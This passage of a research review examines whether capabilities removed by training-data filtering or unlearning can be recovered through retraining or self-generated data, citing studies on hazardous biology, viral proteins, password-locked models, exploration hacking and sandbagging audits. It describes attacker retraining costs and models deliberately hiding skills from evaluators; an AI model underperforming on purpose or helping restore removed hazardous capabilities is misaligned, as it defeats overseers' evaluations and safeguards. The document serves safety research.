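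The pattern held in a model with 7 billion parameters that had trained on web text, with the prediction targets that name capitals left out. The last three saved versions from one training run needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens that training from scratch required, and a second run gave similar figures. Three earlier versions from each run did not reach the level within the budget. Starting from the last version, learning a shuffled list that assigned capitals to the wrong countries took 12 times as many tokens as learning the true one. But the model had read the true capitals in its text throughout training, so this result is weak evidence about facts that a filter removes altogether.

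In a case closer to real data filtering, Marosi and Antal removed documents about the programming language Rust from the training data of another 7-billion-parameter model. After this training, the model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. It closed half of the gap after training on another 9.4 million tokens of unfiltered text, or 2.1% of the 450 million tokens that the unfiltered model had first needed to reach the same accuracy. Closing nine tenths of the gap took 13% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed.

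The 2.1% figure leaves out the roughly 3% of Rust text that the filter missed. If that text counts, the model had seen 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had at the same accuracy, which makes the recovery look much less dramatic. However, smaller models trained with no recognised documents on Rust, astronomy or Chinese also closed half of their gaps with little data, using 1.9–7.5% of the subject's tokens in 11 of 12 cases.

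Second, the filtered model recovered terms much faster than the ability to write working code. On 212 programming tasks, the Rust compiler accepted 18% of the filtered model's attempts as valid programs, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. After 126 million tokens of further training, well after half of the accuracy gap had closed, the filtered model's rate was still 20%. It reached 37% after 500 million tokens.

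These results help explain how general progress produces two trends that Rathi and Radford found when they filtered medical text. Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones, but they needed a smaller share of their training data to catch up.

### Never learned, or learned and removed

Marosi and Antal also compared chess models never trained to reply to check with models that had learned the skill and then lost it. Some lost it because training continued without the skill's targets. Others lost it through unlearning, either by gradient ascent, which changes the weights to make the right answers less likely, or by a method that pushes the model's internal activity in check positions towards a random direction.

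Starting from the same probability of a legal reply, the never-trained models needed 5–20 times as many tokens to recover as the models that had once had the skill. The factor was 4–11 for closing rings in molecules, but only 0.8–2.7 for matching verbs to their subjects in web text, where continued training and gradient ascent had failed to bring the skill down to the never-trained level. Two models with the same score can therefore need very different numbers of tokens to recover, and the difference depends partly on how thoroughly the removal worked.

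When a tenth of the chess targets were returned to training, 5 of the 13 models never trained on the skill reached the required level, compared with 51 of the 52 that had once had it. Half of those 52 had already reached that level after the preparatory steps, before training on any of the returned targets.

The two kinds of model differed most clearly when retraining included no target positions. Models that had unlearned the skill by gradient ascent recovered most of it within 12 steps of ordinary chess training. Of the probability they divided between legal moves and moves that left the king under attack, 81–91% again went to legal moves. That share changed by less than three percentage points in models never trained on the skill. Gradient ascent had only suppressed the skill, and training on other positions was enough to restore most of it.

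If someone retrains an unlearned model on its own outputs and a skill returns, the selector may have contributed nothing, because any training on related material could have had the same effect. Such training does not always restore the skill, however. Molecule models that had unlearned ring-closing through changes to their internal activity still gave the right digit a probability of at most 9% after 240 more training steps without the targets.

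Small leaks also reduce the training needed to recover a skill. Chess models that had trained on 3% of the skill's targets needed about a quarter as much further training as models that had trained on none. A filter that catches 97% of a subject may therefore produce a low test score but provide much less protection than a complete filter.

### How often a checker would find something to keep

The recovery figures above come from real examples. Nobody has run the loop on these models, so what follows is an inference from the success rates that Marosi and Antal measured, using the sampling formula with groups of 16 samples.

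| Task for a never-trained or filtered model | Success rate per sample | Groups of 16 with at least one success | Samples per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reply to a first check | 45–52% | Over 99.9% | About 2 |
| Legal reply when only a block is legal | 39% | Over 99.9% | About 3 |
| Rust program that passes its tests | 3.8% | 46% | About 26 |
| Correct digit to close a ring | 0.04% | 0.6% | 2,500 |

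The third column is somewhat optimistic because it is calculated as if every position or task were equally hard, but the successes will cluster on the easier ones.

In chess, the loop could easily collect enough data. Any chess program can check whether a reply is legal, and about half of the model's replies would pass, so collecting 3,000 legal replies would take fewer than 7,000 samples. In one experiment, Marosi and Antal gave a small model about 3,000 real replies to first checks. This raised the probability of a legal reply from 57% to 86% when a knight gave check, and from 39% to about 62% when only a block was legal. The model might learn somewhat less from its own legal replies than from moves chosen by human players, but it already ranks legal replies almost as well as a fully trained model. One or two rounds would probably restore most of the skill.

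The choice of practice positions would matter, though. When Marosi and Antal trained the same model only on replies to knight checks, which nobody can block, its probability of replying legally in positions that required a block fell from 39% to 35%. A model that has never seen a check may also rarely produce one in its own games, so someone would have to supply varied positions.

For molecules, the answer depends on what the checker can verify. Suppose it can verify whether a single digit correctly closes a ring. In Marosi and Antal's experiment, one training step on about 1,700 real closing digits raised the correct digit's probability from 0.0004 to 0.043. At the starting probability, collecting 1,700 correct digits by sampling would take about 4 million attempts, but each is one character long, so this takes little computation. If training on the sampled digits worked as well as training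 on real ones, the next 1,700 would take only about 40,000 attempts. It may well be less effective, because the first successes could come from a narrow set of easy rings.

Finding correct examples would be much harder if the checker could evaluate only finished molecules. If a molecule needs three closing digits and each has an independent 0.0004 chance of being right, all three will be right about once in 16 billion attempts. The true odds are better because a ring can often close in more than one valid place, but starting with single-ring molecules would be far more practical. The checker would also have to reject molecules without rings. Ordinary chemistry software accepts them as valid, so a loop that kept every valid molecule could teach the model to avoid opening rings instead of how to close them.

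The Rust model falls in between. Helped by Rust text that the filter missed, it passed the hidden tests in 3.8% of its attempts, so a selector with those tests would have found correct programs for at least some tasks. The compiler alone would be a much weaker selector, because only about a fifth of the filtered model's programs that compiled also passed the tests. A loop that kept whatever compiled would train on roughly four wrong programs for every right one.

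## Measurements on models filtered for safety

Marosi and Antal withheld harmless skills to study how models learn them. Other researchers have filtered whole subjects out of the training data to test this as a safeguard, then tried to undo it by training the models on the missing material. They used real material, such as research papers or protein sequences, which should teach a model more than its own guesses would. Their results therefore suggest an upper limit on what the generate-select-retrain loop could recover with the same amount of training.

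### Retraining on biology papers

O'Brien and colleagues trained a set of models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the filter. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the original questions by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version that compares the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, without showing the options together.

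On the multiple-choice version, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the models with the two main filters scored 34% and 35%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. On the other version, filtering lowered the score from 36% to between 24% and 27%, which is about chance. Scores on general knowledge hardly changed. Practice on about 99,000 other multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores equally, by about two points, so unfamiliarity with the test format doesn't explain the gap.

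The researchers then retrained the models for 10,000 steps, or weight updates, on 305 million tokens of research papers. This was a demanding test because the papers came from the same collection as the exam questions. The filtered models improved, but O'Brien and colleagues report that they still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end. In earlier work, safeguards added after training had usually failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien's team used one such safeguard for comparison, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. It failed after a small amount of retraining.

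Retraining on Wikipedia articles also undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Similarly, training Marosi and Antal's chess models on ordinary games restored a skill that unlearning had suppressed, but not one the models had never learned. Extra training alone is therefore unlikely to restore filtered knowledge. If the loop restored it, the knowledge would have to come from the selector or from what the model could infer from related material.

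A higher test score would not be enough to show that a filtered model had recovered the excluded capability. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite research papers to contain false biology, expecting that training on them would further reduce the filtered models' knowledge. Instead, it often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that text about biology, whether true or false, helped the models pick up on cues in the questions. A filtered model's own writing about biology would also be mostly false, so training on it could likewise raise scores without restoring the capability.

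Supplying the information directly worked much better than retraining. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, a filtered model scored close to chance. With the relevant abstract in its prompt, it did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to read and use them. (Training such prompt material into the weights is a kind of distillation.)

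### What the 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, then estimated how much computation it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text as well as each filtered one. For the largest model with medical tokens removed, this was about 1/7,000 of the computation used to train it. When they removed whole documents instead, it was about 1/30.

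The larger figure, 7,000, is probably best read as "thousands". Training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes about 6PD arithmetic operations. Rathi and Radford increased D in proportion to P, so computation grew with the square of the model's size. Their smallest model used about one 870th as much computation as their largest. The estimate of one 7,000th is well below that, so it seems to rely on extending a trend line past the smallest model they trained.

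The 7,000-fold slowdown describes how little medicine the model knows before retraining, not how much more compute retraining takes. The models with token filtering scored around chance on two medical exams, and a judge model rated their answers to everyday health questions 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's. They could produce medical words but rarely used them properly. One answer began by saying that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A selector would need to know a good deal of medicine to choose among such answers, and would have few correct ones to choose from.

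Rathi and Radford measured recovery separately, by training the models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity towards a random direction. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with documents removed needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as the unlearned model. The factor was 3 for loss masking and 13 for token removal. Recovery therefore took about nine times as many tokens after token removal as after document removal, although the slowdowns from the two methods differ by a factor of more than 200.

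The factor of 1.5 looks much worse for document filtering than O'Brien and colleagues' result, in which filtering outlasted circuit breaking by more than a factor of ten. The two studies used different unlearning methods and measured recovery to different points. Rathi and Radford counted the tokens needed to match the unfiltered model completely. Their unlearned model recovered steeply at the start of retraining, while the filtered models improved more gradually. An attacker who needs only most of the lost ability would therefore see a bigger difference between unlearning and filtering than one who needs all of it.

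### Removing viral proteins

Language models learn about a subject from many kinds of text, which makes it hard to define what a filter should remove. This is easier for proteins, because databases record which organism each one comes from. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written as a string of letters. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in hidden letters. They trained some models on data that included viral proteins and others on data that didn't. Their strictest filter also removed close relatives of those proteins from other organisms, and took out 4.8% of the database.

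Filtering hurt larger models more than smaller ones. One test measured how well the models' rankings of mutations by their effect on a protein correlated with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, the unfiltered model's correlation rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest sizes, while a filtered model's rose by only 0.071. For other proteins, the two improved equally. At least on this test, then, the larger filtered models gained little on viral proteins from what they learned from other data.

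Retraining on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case, restoring the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to fill in hidden letters, cost $47 to $79 in computing time. The recovery also seems to extend beyond the test scores. After the same further training on mutations, a restored model and an unfiltered one scored within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins.

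One result suggests that a model can partly recover an excluded ability without the excluded data. The researchers trained a filtered model on laboratory measurements for non-viral proteins only. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same training closed 33% of the gap. Some of the gain may come from learning the task itself, since the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. The filtered model also learned from outside information, because the measurements came from experiments rather than its own predictions.

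### Ten thousand steps or under $100

The protein researchers also estimated the cost of O'Brien and colleagues' retraining experiment, which O'Brien's team reported took about 17 hours on two graphics processors (GPUs). The protein researchers take this figure to cover all four retraining runs, so one run would take about ten GPU-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. "Resists 10,000 steps" and "reversible for under $100" therefore describe the same training run. O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining speed supports the four-run reading, because at that speed one GPU would process 305 million tokens in about nine hours.

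But the second description goes too far. After the $50 run, the filtered models were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one, so $50 is the price of partial recovery. Nobody has measured the price of full recovery for these models. It could be ten times higher and still be only $500, if the attacker had enough suitable text.

O'Brien and colleagues themselves note that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. The run used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining. They claim resistance relative to other safeguards, and that claim holds up, but the barrier is low relative to an attacker's budget.

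The amount of returned data may explain why the protein models recovered fully and the language models did not. Both kinds of retraining took similar computation, roughly 10 to 25 exaFLOPs for the largest models (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). But the protein researchers could use everything their filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues' filter had removed tens of millions of documents, most of them probably harmless, and their retraining used about 24,000 papers. Those papers covered the exam subjects closely but left out most of the surrounding science.

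### Whether recovery gets cheaper with size

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to recover. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports the opposite. These are its figures for filling in hidden letters after the strictest filter, on the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover:

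| Parameters | Computation to recover (exaFLOPs) | Approximate tokens (billions) | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 0.13 | Under 0.05% |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.26–0.39 | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.92–1.05 | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.8–1.3 | 0.25–0.42% |

The last two columns are estimates from the computation figures and the study's training schedule. The ranges reflect how often the researchers tested the models.

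As models grow, the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery can fall while the total compute rises, which resolves part of the conflict. If a model with P parameters needs a share s of its D pretraining tokens to recover, that takes about 6PsD FLOPs. Rathi and Radford used about 20 tokens per parameter, so for their models this becomes 120sP². Between their smallest and largest models, P² grows about 870-fold, so the total compute rises unless the share falls by more than that.

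That doesn't explain why the share itself rose in the protein models. A likely reason is that every protein model trained on the same 315 billion tokens, while the tokens needed for recovery grew two- to fivefold between 150 million and 3 billion parameters. If pretraining tokens had grown 20-fold with model size, as they would have on Rathi and Radford's schedule, the share would have fallen with the same recovery figures.

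This calculation is only a rough guide, because longer pretraining would also have changed the gap to recover. At 650 million parameters, the damage from filtering kept growing throughout training. The protein researchers found that larger models learned faster per step of retraining but had a larger gap to close, and the second effect was stronger. In Marosi and Antal's account of general progress, better models likewise gain more from a subject's own data and learn it more efficiently when it is reintroduced.

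The table gives only weak evidence that the share rises between the two largest models, because their ranges overlap. The rise in computation is much clearer, but it is still far too small to stop a well-funded attacker. Neither study shows whether it would continue in models hundreds of times larger. Rathi and Radford say it might not, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip past the filter.

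### When self-generated data could do better

Self-generated data would normally be a weaker substitute for the papers and sequences in these experiments. If training on accurate documents doesn't fully restore a filtered language model's capabilities, training on its own mostly inaccurate documents should restore less. This inference could fail in several ways.

The retraining tests mainly measured knowledge, and training on curated self-generated data might be better at teaching a skill. In Marosi and Antal's Rust experiment, the filtered model recovered the language's vocabulary long before it could write working programs. Selecting the model's programs by running them would train that ability directly, while training on more Rust code might improve it only slowly. O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about biology, so their results cannot show whether practice would recover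 practical skills faster than training on papers would.

A loop of generating and selecting data can also run for longer than training on papers, because good papers are limited and a model can keep producing new attempts for as long as someone pays for the computing time. If a reliable selector accepts even a small share of these attempts, the training set could eventually become larger than the collection of papers it replaces. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that their attacks set only a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

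Finally, a filtered model may retain knowledge that its outputs don't normally show. O'Brien's filtered models still scored well above chance on the multiple-choice test, though part of that may be skill at guessing. If the scores also reflect real knowledge, training on a model's own text might bring it out better than training on unfamiliar documents, as it did for Qwen2.5-0.5B in Alemohammad and colleagues' tests. A loop could then beat real data at recovering knowledge the filter missed, but not at supplying knowledge the filter removed.

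OpenAI came closest to testing a loop on a filtered model. It had filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data of gpt-oss, its open-weight language model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) then used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as possible in biology and computer security, imitating an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The model learned from its own attempts, as in the loop, but it also had a web browser, questions written by experts, and exercises that another OpenAI model had helped write.

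After this training, gpt-oss did substantially better on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It still scored below OpenAI's o3, an earlier closed model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. It also fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had made training data specifically for that task. These results are weak evidence for or against the loop, because the training added too much outside knowledge to attribute the gains to selection. There was also no unfiltered version of gpt-oss to show how much capability the filtering had removed.

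### Whether data is the bottleneck

O'Brien and colleagues argue that, because retraining is cheap, an attacker's main obstacle may be finding good data. They note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. They also infer that data on dangerous subjects would be harder to assemble than WMDP's harmless substitutes. They hope filtering holds up well enough against attackers who are short of data.

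The $200,000 is a rough guide to that cost. It includes writing and checking exam questions, which an attacker could skip, and the training papers were already published. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the results of training on it. Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, later said it was unclear how much of a barrier the data would be.

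The argument is weaker still for biological models. The protein researchers left the cost of data out of their estimates because most of the relevant sequences are public. An attacker may not need all of them either. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes retraining Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, on part of the excluded material. The model soon predicted a related species left out of the retraining about as well as it predicted ordinary pretraining data, though this is far from being able to design anything harmful. The transfer may be limited to close relatives, since removing some groups of viruses from the protein models' training data had little effect on performance on the others.

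The argument is strongest for knowledge that experts rarely write down. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice probably couldn't have built some of their biology datasets. These included material on practical laboratory know-how, developed with a specialist company.

Self-generated data would remove the need to collect documents, but whoever selects the data would need expertise instead. Suppose that a filtered model answers 4% of expert questions correctly. An expert would then have to read about 25 answers to find each good one. Reading is quicker than writing, so this could save time at first, and the share of good answers should grow with each round. But someone who knows enough to recognise a correct answer could also write training material or correct the model's mistakes.

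An answer key to a multiple-choice exam would not solve this problem because, like STaR's checker, it would accept lucky guesses along with their worthless reasoning. The model would mainly learn the answers in the key, which might raise its score on those questions without improving it on others.

Self-generated data could replace expert data more fully in programming, where a machine can check the results, than in much of hazardous biology, where checking can require laboratory work. A shortage of expert data may therefore be a real obstacle in subjects where results are hard to check, and less important where automatic checks already exist.

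### What developers say they filter

For each of ten organisations, Casper and colleagues read the technical report of its most downloaded open-weight language model released between January and October 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety. The reports on Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 did so in one to three sentences, those from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft in a paragraph, and IBM's in a separate section. Some of these passages were about later stages of training, not pretraining. The other four reports, including DeepSeek-R1's, didn't mention safety filtering, though the models' developers may still have done it.

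Only OpenAI reported retraining its model to see what an attacker could recover. O'Brien and colleagues found in August 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned safety filtering had described how they did it, how much data they removed or what effect it had. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a model lacked a dangerous skill, had partly learned it or had learned it but was trained to refuse requests for it.

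OpenAI did give some detail in its retraining study, published the same month. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from GPT-4o, an earlier model, and that the company roughly halved several biology datasets. To estimate the effect, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two did about equally well on biology tests. The comparison is better evidence about the halving than about the filters. Halving was unlikely to have achieved much, because in Marosi and Antal's chess experiment a model trained on only 3% of the examples needed far less retraining than one trained on none.

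In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about weapons of mass destruction and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Another version of the filter added a second check by a much larger model, which had been the best at recognising harmful documents in a preliminary test. Models trained with this version scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than models trained without filtering. A developer's description of its filter therefore cannot replace measurements of the trained model. Chen's team left the effect of retraining to future work, and Anthropic, which published the experiment, did not say whether it filters its released models in the same way.

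Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. According to the protein researchers, Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins, and its developers reported that this made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in such proteins. These exclusions are easier to state because they follow biological categories. However, an attacker can use the same categories to identify what is missing, and much of the missing data is public.

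A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt, so advocates of filtering recommend combining it with other safeguards. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking prevented such use, but filtering held up much better than circuit breaking under retraining. Filtering can also make refusal training more effective. After Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions, the model with medical tokens filtered from its training data declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary requests.

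These combined defences are most useful when the developer controls the model and can restrict both retraining and access to documents. Someone who downloads the weights faces neither restriction. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on the biology papers and also put the relevant abstracts in the prompt, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

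## Experiments on suppressed and unlearned capabilities

Filtering training data is meant to keep a model from learning a skill. If a model learned the skill and later training suppressed it, the weights may still hold most of what the skill requires, and retraining only has to change when the model uses it. That takes far less information than teaching the skill. In principle, choosing between two existing behaviours takes only one bit. A model's own outputs could supply that information if some of them show the skill.

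### Skills hidden behind a password

Researchers studying hidden skills need to know that the skills exist, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid skills in models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They could then measure a model's full ability by entering the password. They locked skills in programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code, then tried to restore them without the password.

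On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the letter of a correct option contains much less information than a worked solution. Examples from one subject also restored performance in other locked subjects, sometimes even when these had different passwords. Examples from a subject the researchers had never locked helped much less.

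The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model that was often wrong. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their own performance with the password, no matter how many Llama-7B answers they were trained on.

The researchers then removed the demonstrations and trained the locked model on its own answers. The model answered a batch of problems, an automatic checker scored the answers, and the model trained on the best tenth before answering the next batch. In programming and fault-finding, the model's own outputs and a reliable checker were enough to recover most of the hidden performance.

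The loop did much worse in mathematics. The locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at the competition problems in the test, so the checker had few correct answers to select. A model locked into producing random tokens didn't recover at all. The password showed that both models still had the skill, but while locked they produced too few correct answers, as a model that had never learned the skill would. A demonstration avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to find the good answer by sampling.

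Greenblatt and colleagues note that their models may be easier to unlock than models with naturally hidden skills. They had trained the weak model on the strong model's answers, so even the locked behaviour showed some traces of skill. They had also trained the skill just before locking it, which may have made it unusually prominent. To test whether a lock added to a finished model is especially shallow, they trained small models from scratch on data that already included the lock. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, though the amount was still small.

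### Stronger locks

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built locks that reinforcement learning often could not undo. Their models followed a deliberate strategy for failing, such as writing code that ran but contained a logical error, rather than imitating a weaker model. In one programming experiment, the model passed about 65% of tests normally and about 20% when a trigger in the prompt activated the lock. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers raised a lightly locked version's score two- to threefold but barely changed a heavily locked version's. Training on good solutions from a smaller model restored both versions' performance.

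The choice of strategy mattered more than how consistently the model followed it. On a test with four options per question, Jang and colleagues made one model choose any wrong answer and another choose the shortest answer. Reinforcement learning raised the first model's accuracy from 25% to over 50% but did not improve the second's. GRPO, the method they used, learns nothing from a group of identical answers, so it can learn little from a model that keeps choosing the shortest option. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the second model chose another option about a fifth of the time.

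A loop can therefore fail even when the skill is fully present. Supervised training is harder for a model to resist, and Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) rate ordinary password-locked models as not robust to further training in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

Researchers can also mistake new learning for a hidden skill. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models, two of them with hidden skills, and another team tried to identify those two. Training on a single correct demonstration fully restored the skills of both. But it also raised the scores of some models with no hidden skills, in one case by 10 percentage points on a science test. Even with this method, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly.

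On a set of computer-security exercises, entering the password raised one locked model's score by 13 points, while training it on one demonstration raised the score by about 35. More than half of the gain from training therefore went beyond what the lock had hidden.

### Recovery after harmless training

Unlearned models have no password that unlocks the removed capability, so researchers have to infer what remains from what they can recover. Most tests check only the model's most probable answer. *Leak@k* (2025) instead sampled many answers and found that supposedly forgotten information still came out. Once the first token of a forgotten answer appeared, the model assigned much higher probability to the rest. A selector that recognised the forgotten answers would therefore have found some among these models' samples to keep as training data.

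*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained small decoders to predict forgotten answers from the internal activity of unlearned models, then tested them on answers left out of the decoders' training. Much of the forgotten content was still recoverable, even when the model failed every multiple-choice question about it.

Further training can restore unlearned content without any selection. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark that retrains unlearned models on text that does not contain the forgotten answers. Researchers call recovery from such text *benign relearning*. For models that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, the texts ranged from descriptions of Harry Potter himself, to text about wizards and magic in general, to meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler. Recovery seemed stronger when the text was closer to the forgotten subject.

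Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the comparison had been uneven because the sets of text differed in size, so some models had received more training than others. The ranking also depended on when the researchers measured it. When the models received equal training and were judged by their best result along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, the filler text worked about as well as the other two sets.

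One study tested the hypothesis that sentence structure matters more than subject when retraining restores unlearned knowledge. It used TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers first made models unlearn ten of the authors. The test then gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. One retraining set asked other questions about the unlearned authors and included their names. Another asked for the full names of different authors in almost the same wording as the test. The similarly worded questions consistently restored more names. In one comparison, they restored names after a few updates, while the questions about the unlearned authors restored none even after much longer training.

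This is strong evidence that the names were still in the weights. An answer counted only if it contained the exact full name, such as "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". The similarly worded questions did not contain the forgotten names, and a model could hardly have guessed them.

A loop might have the same effect by accident. When an unlearned model answers questions about the forgotten subject, even its wrong answers are likely to resemble the forgotten ones in structure. Training on these answers could restore the right ones even if the selector is useless, just as training on ordinary games restored the unlearned chess models' replies to check.

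Benign relearning doesn't seem inevitable. Yoon, Hong and colleagues reduced it by rewriting the material in many forms before unlearning it. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that with a method called JensUn++, the forgotten knowledge did not return after harmless retraining, including when the models unlearned several topics in a row.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting by whether the model's other abilities survive and whether the lost performance returns after brief retraining. The ideal is to remove the target permanently without damaging other abilities. They found this extremely hard to achieve and identified only one case that seemed to qualify.

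Single removal requests mostly caused mild, reversible forgetting. One method lowered a model's accuracy on the forgotten material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the method's strength, and one training pass over that material brought it back to about 77%. After many requests in a row, some models lost their general abilities too. Retraining restored some of these models almost completely, but not others.

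Xu and colleagues explain the recoveries by noting that small changes near a model's output can ruin its answers while leaving most of its internal features intact. In models that had collapsed but could still recover, only retraining restored performance; changing the prompt, adding examples to it and compressing the weights all failed. A self-training loop would probably have trouble starting in such a model because there would be few good outputs to select, even though other training could repair the model.

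However, retraining on the forgotten material itself restored performance fastest. Retraining on text from the retained data or from unrelated subjects took longer. When a model is retrained on the forgotten material, it may be recovering what survived in its weights or learning the material again.

### When fast recovery is evidence of hidden knowledge

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many tests cannot distinguish between these explanations. They cite an experiment in which training on five retained examples raised an unlearned model's accuracy on a biology test from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to its original 64.4%. Such a rapid recovery appears to show that unlearning had not removed the knowledge.

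To see what a model can learn from retraining alone, they used Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU existed, which could not have known anything about TOFU's invented authors. After training on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, the model did significantly better on questions about others. Facts about one author don't help answer questions about another, so the model must have picked up patterns in how the questions and answers were written. In an unlearned model, the same improvement could easily be mistaken for recovered knowledge.

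Some tests search for a string of text that makes an unlearned model answer correctly, but the string itself can supply the answers. Feng and colleagues estimate that a 100-token string can carry about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 needed to encode correct answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions. They demonstrated the problem by finding such a string with a model copy that had memorised the test. Adding it to the prompt raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

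The right control is a model trained the same way but without the forgotten data. Researchers would give it the same retraining as the unlearned model, and only the unlearned model's additional recovery would count as evidence of hidden knowledge. The chess experiments had this control, but such comparisons are rare for large language models because training another model from scratch is expensive.

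Image models are cheaper to retrain. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, used this control in an experiment that resembles the loop more closely than most relearning tests do. They started with image classifiers that had unlearned one category. Instead of using real images, they generated random points in the space of a classifier's internal features and used the classifier's own confidence to select some. They labelled the points it was least sure about as the forgotten category and retrained only its final layer. The table gives the average accuracy on real images of the forgotten category, for one type of network and three collections of images:

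| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 94.7% | 79.6% | 70.2% |
| Never trained on the category | 32.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| Unlearned with Bad Teacher | 96.2% | 97.1% | 44.2% |
| Unlearned with DELETE | 95.2% | 61.4% | 33.8% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 33.2% | 75.0% | 35.8% |
| Unlearned with Negative Gradient+ | 23.1% | 69.3% | 30.6% |

Before this retraining, all the models except the original scored below 4% on the forgotten category. After it, the control reached about 33% on CIFAR-10 without ever having seen the category. It may have got some of these pictures right by elimination, since a picture that fits none of the nine familiar categories probably belongs to the tenth. DELETE's 95% is evidence of hidden knowledge, but SCRUB's 33% is not, because it only matches the control. On TinyImageNet, eight of the ten unlearning methods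 that Dehghani and colleagues tested recovered less on average than the control.

The highest figures probably overstate the recovery. Bad Teacher's 97.1% is well above the original model's 79.6%, and its accuracy on the other CIFAR-100 categories fell by about six points. The retrained classifier was assigning too many images to the forgotten category. Recognising a category is also much easier than writing a correct program or explanation, so these percentages are weak evidence of how well the loop would work on a language model. The experiments do show that self-generated data can restore a suppressed ability in some models, and that some recovery is possible without any hidden memory.

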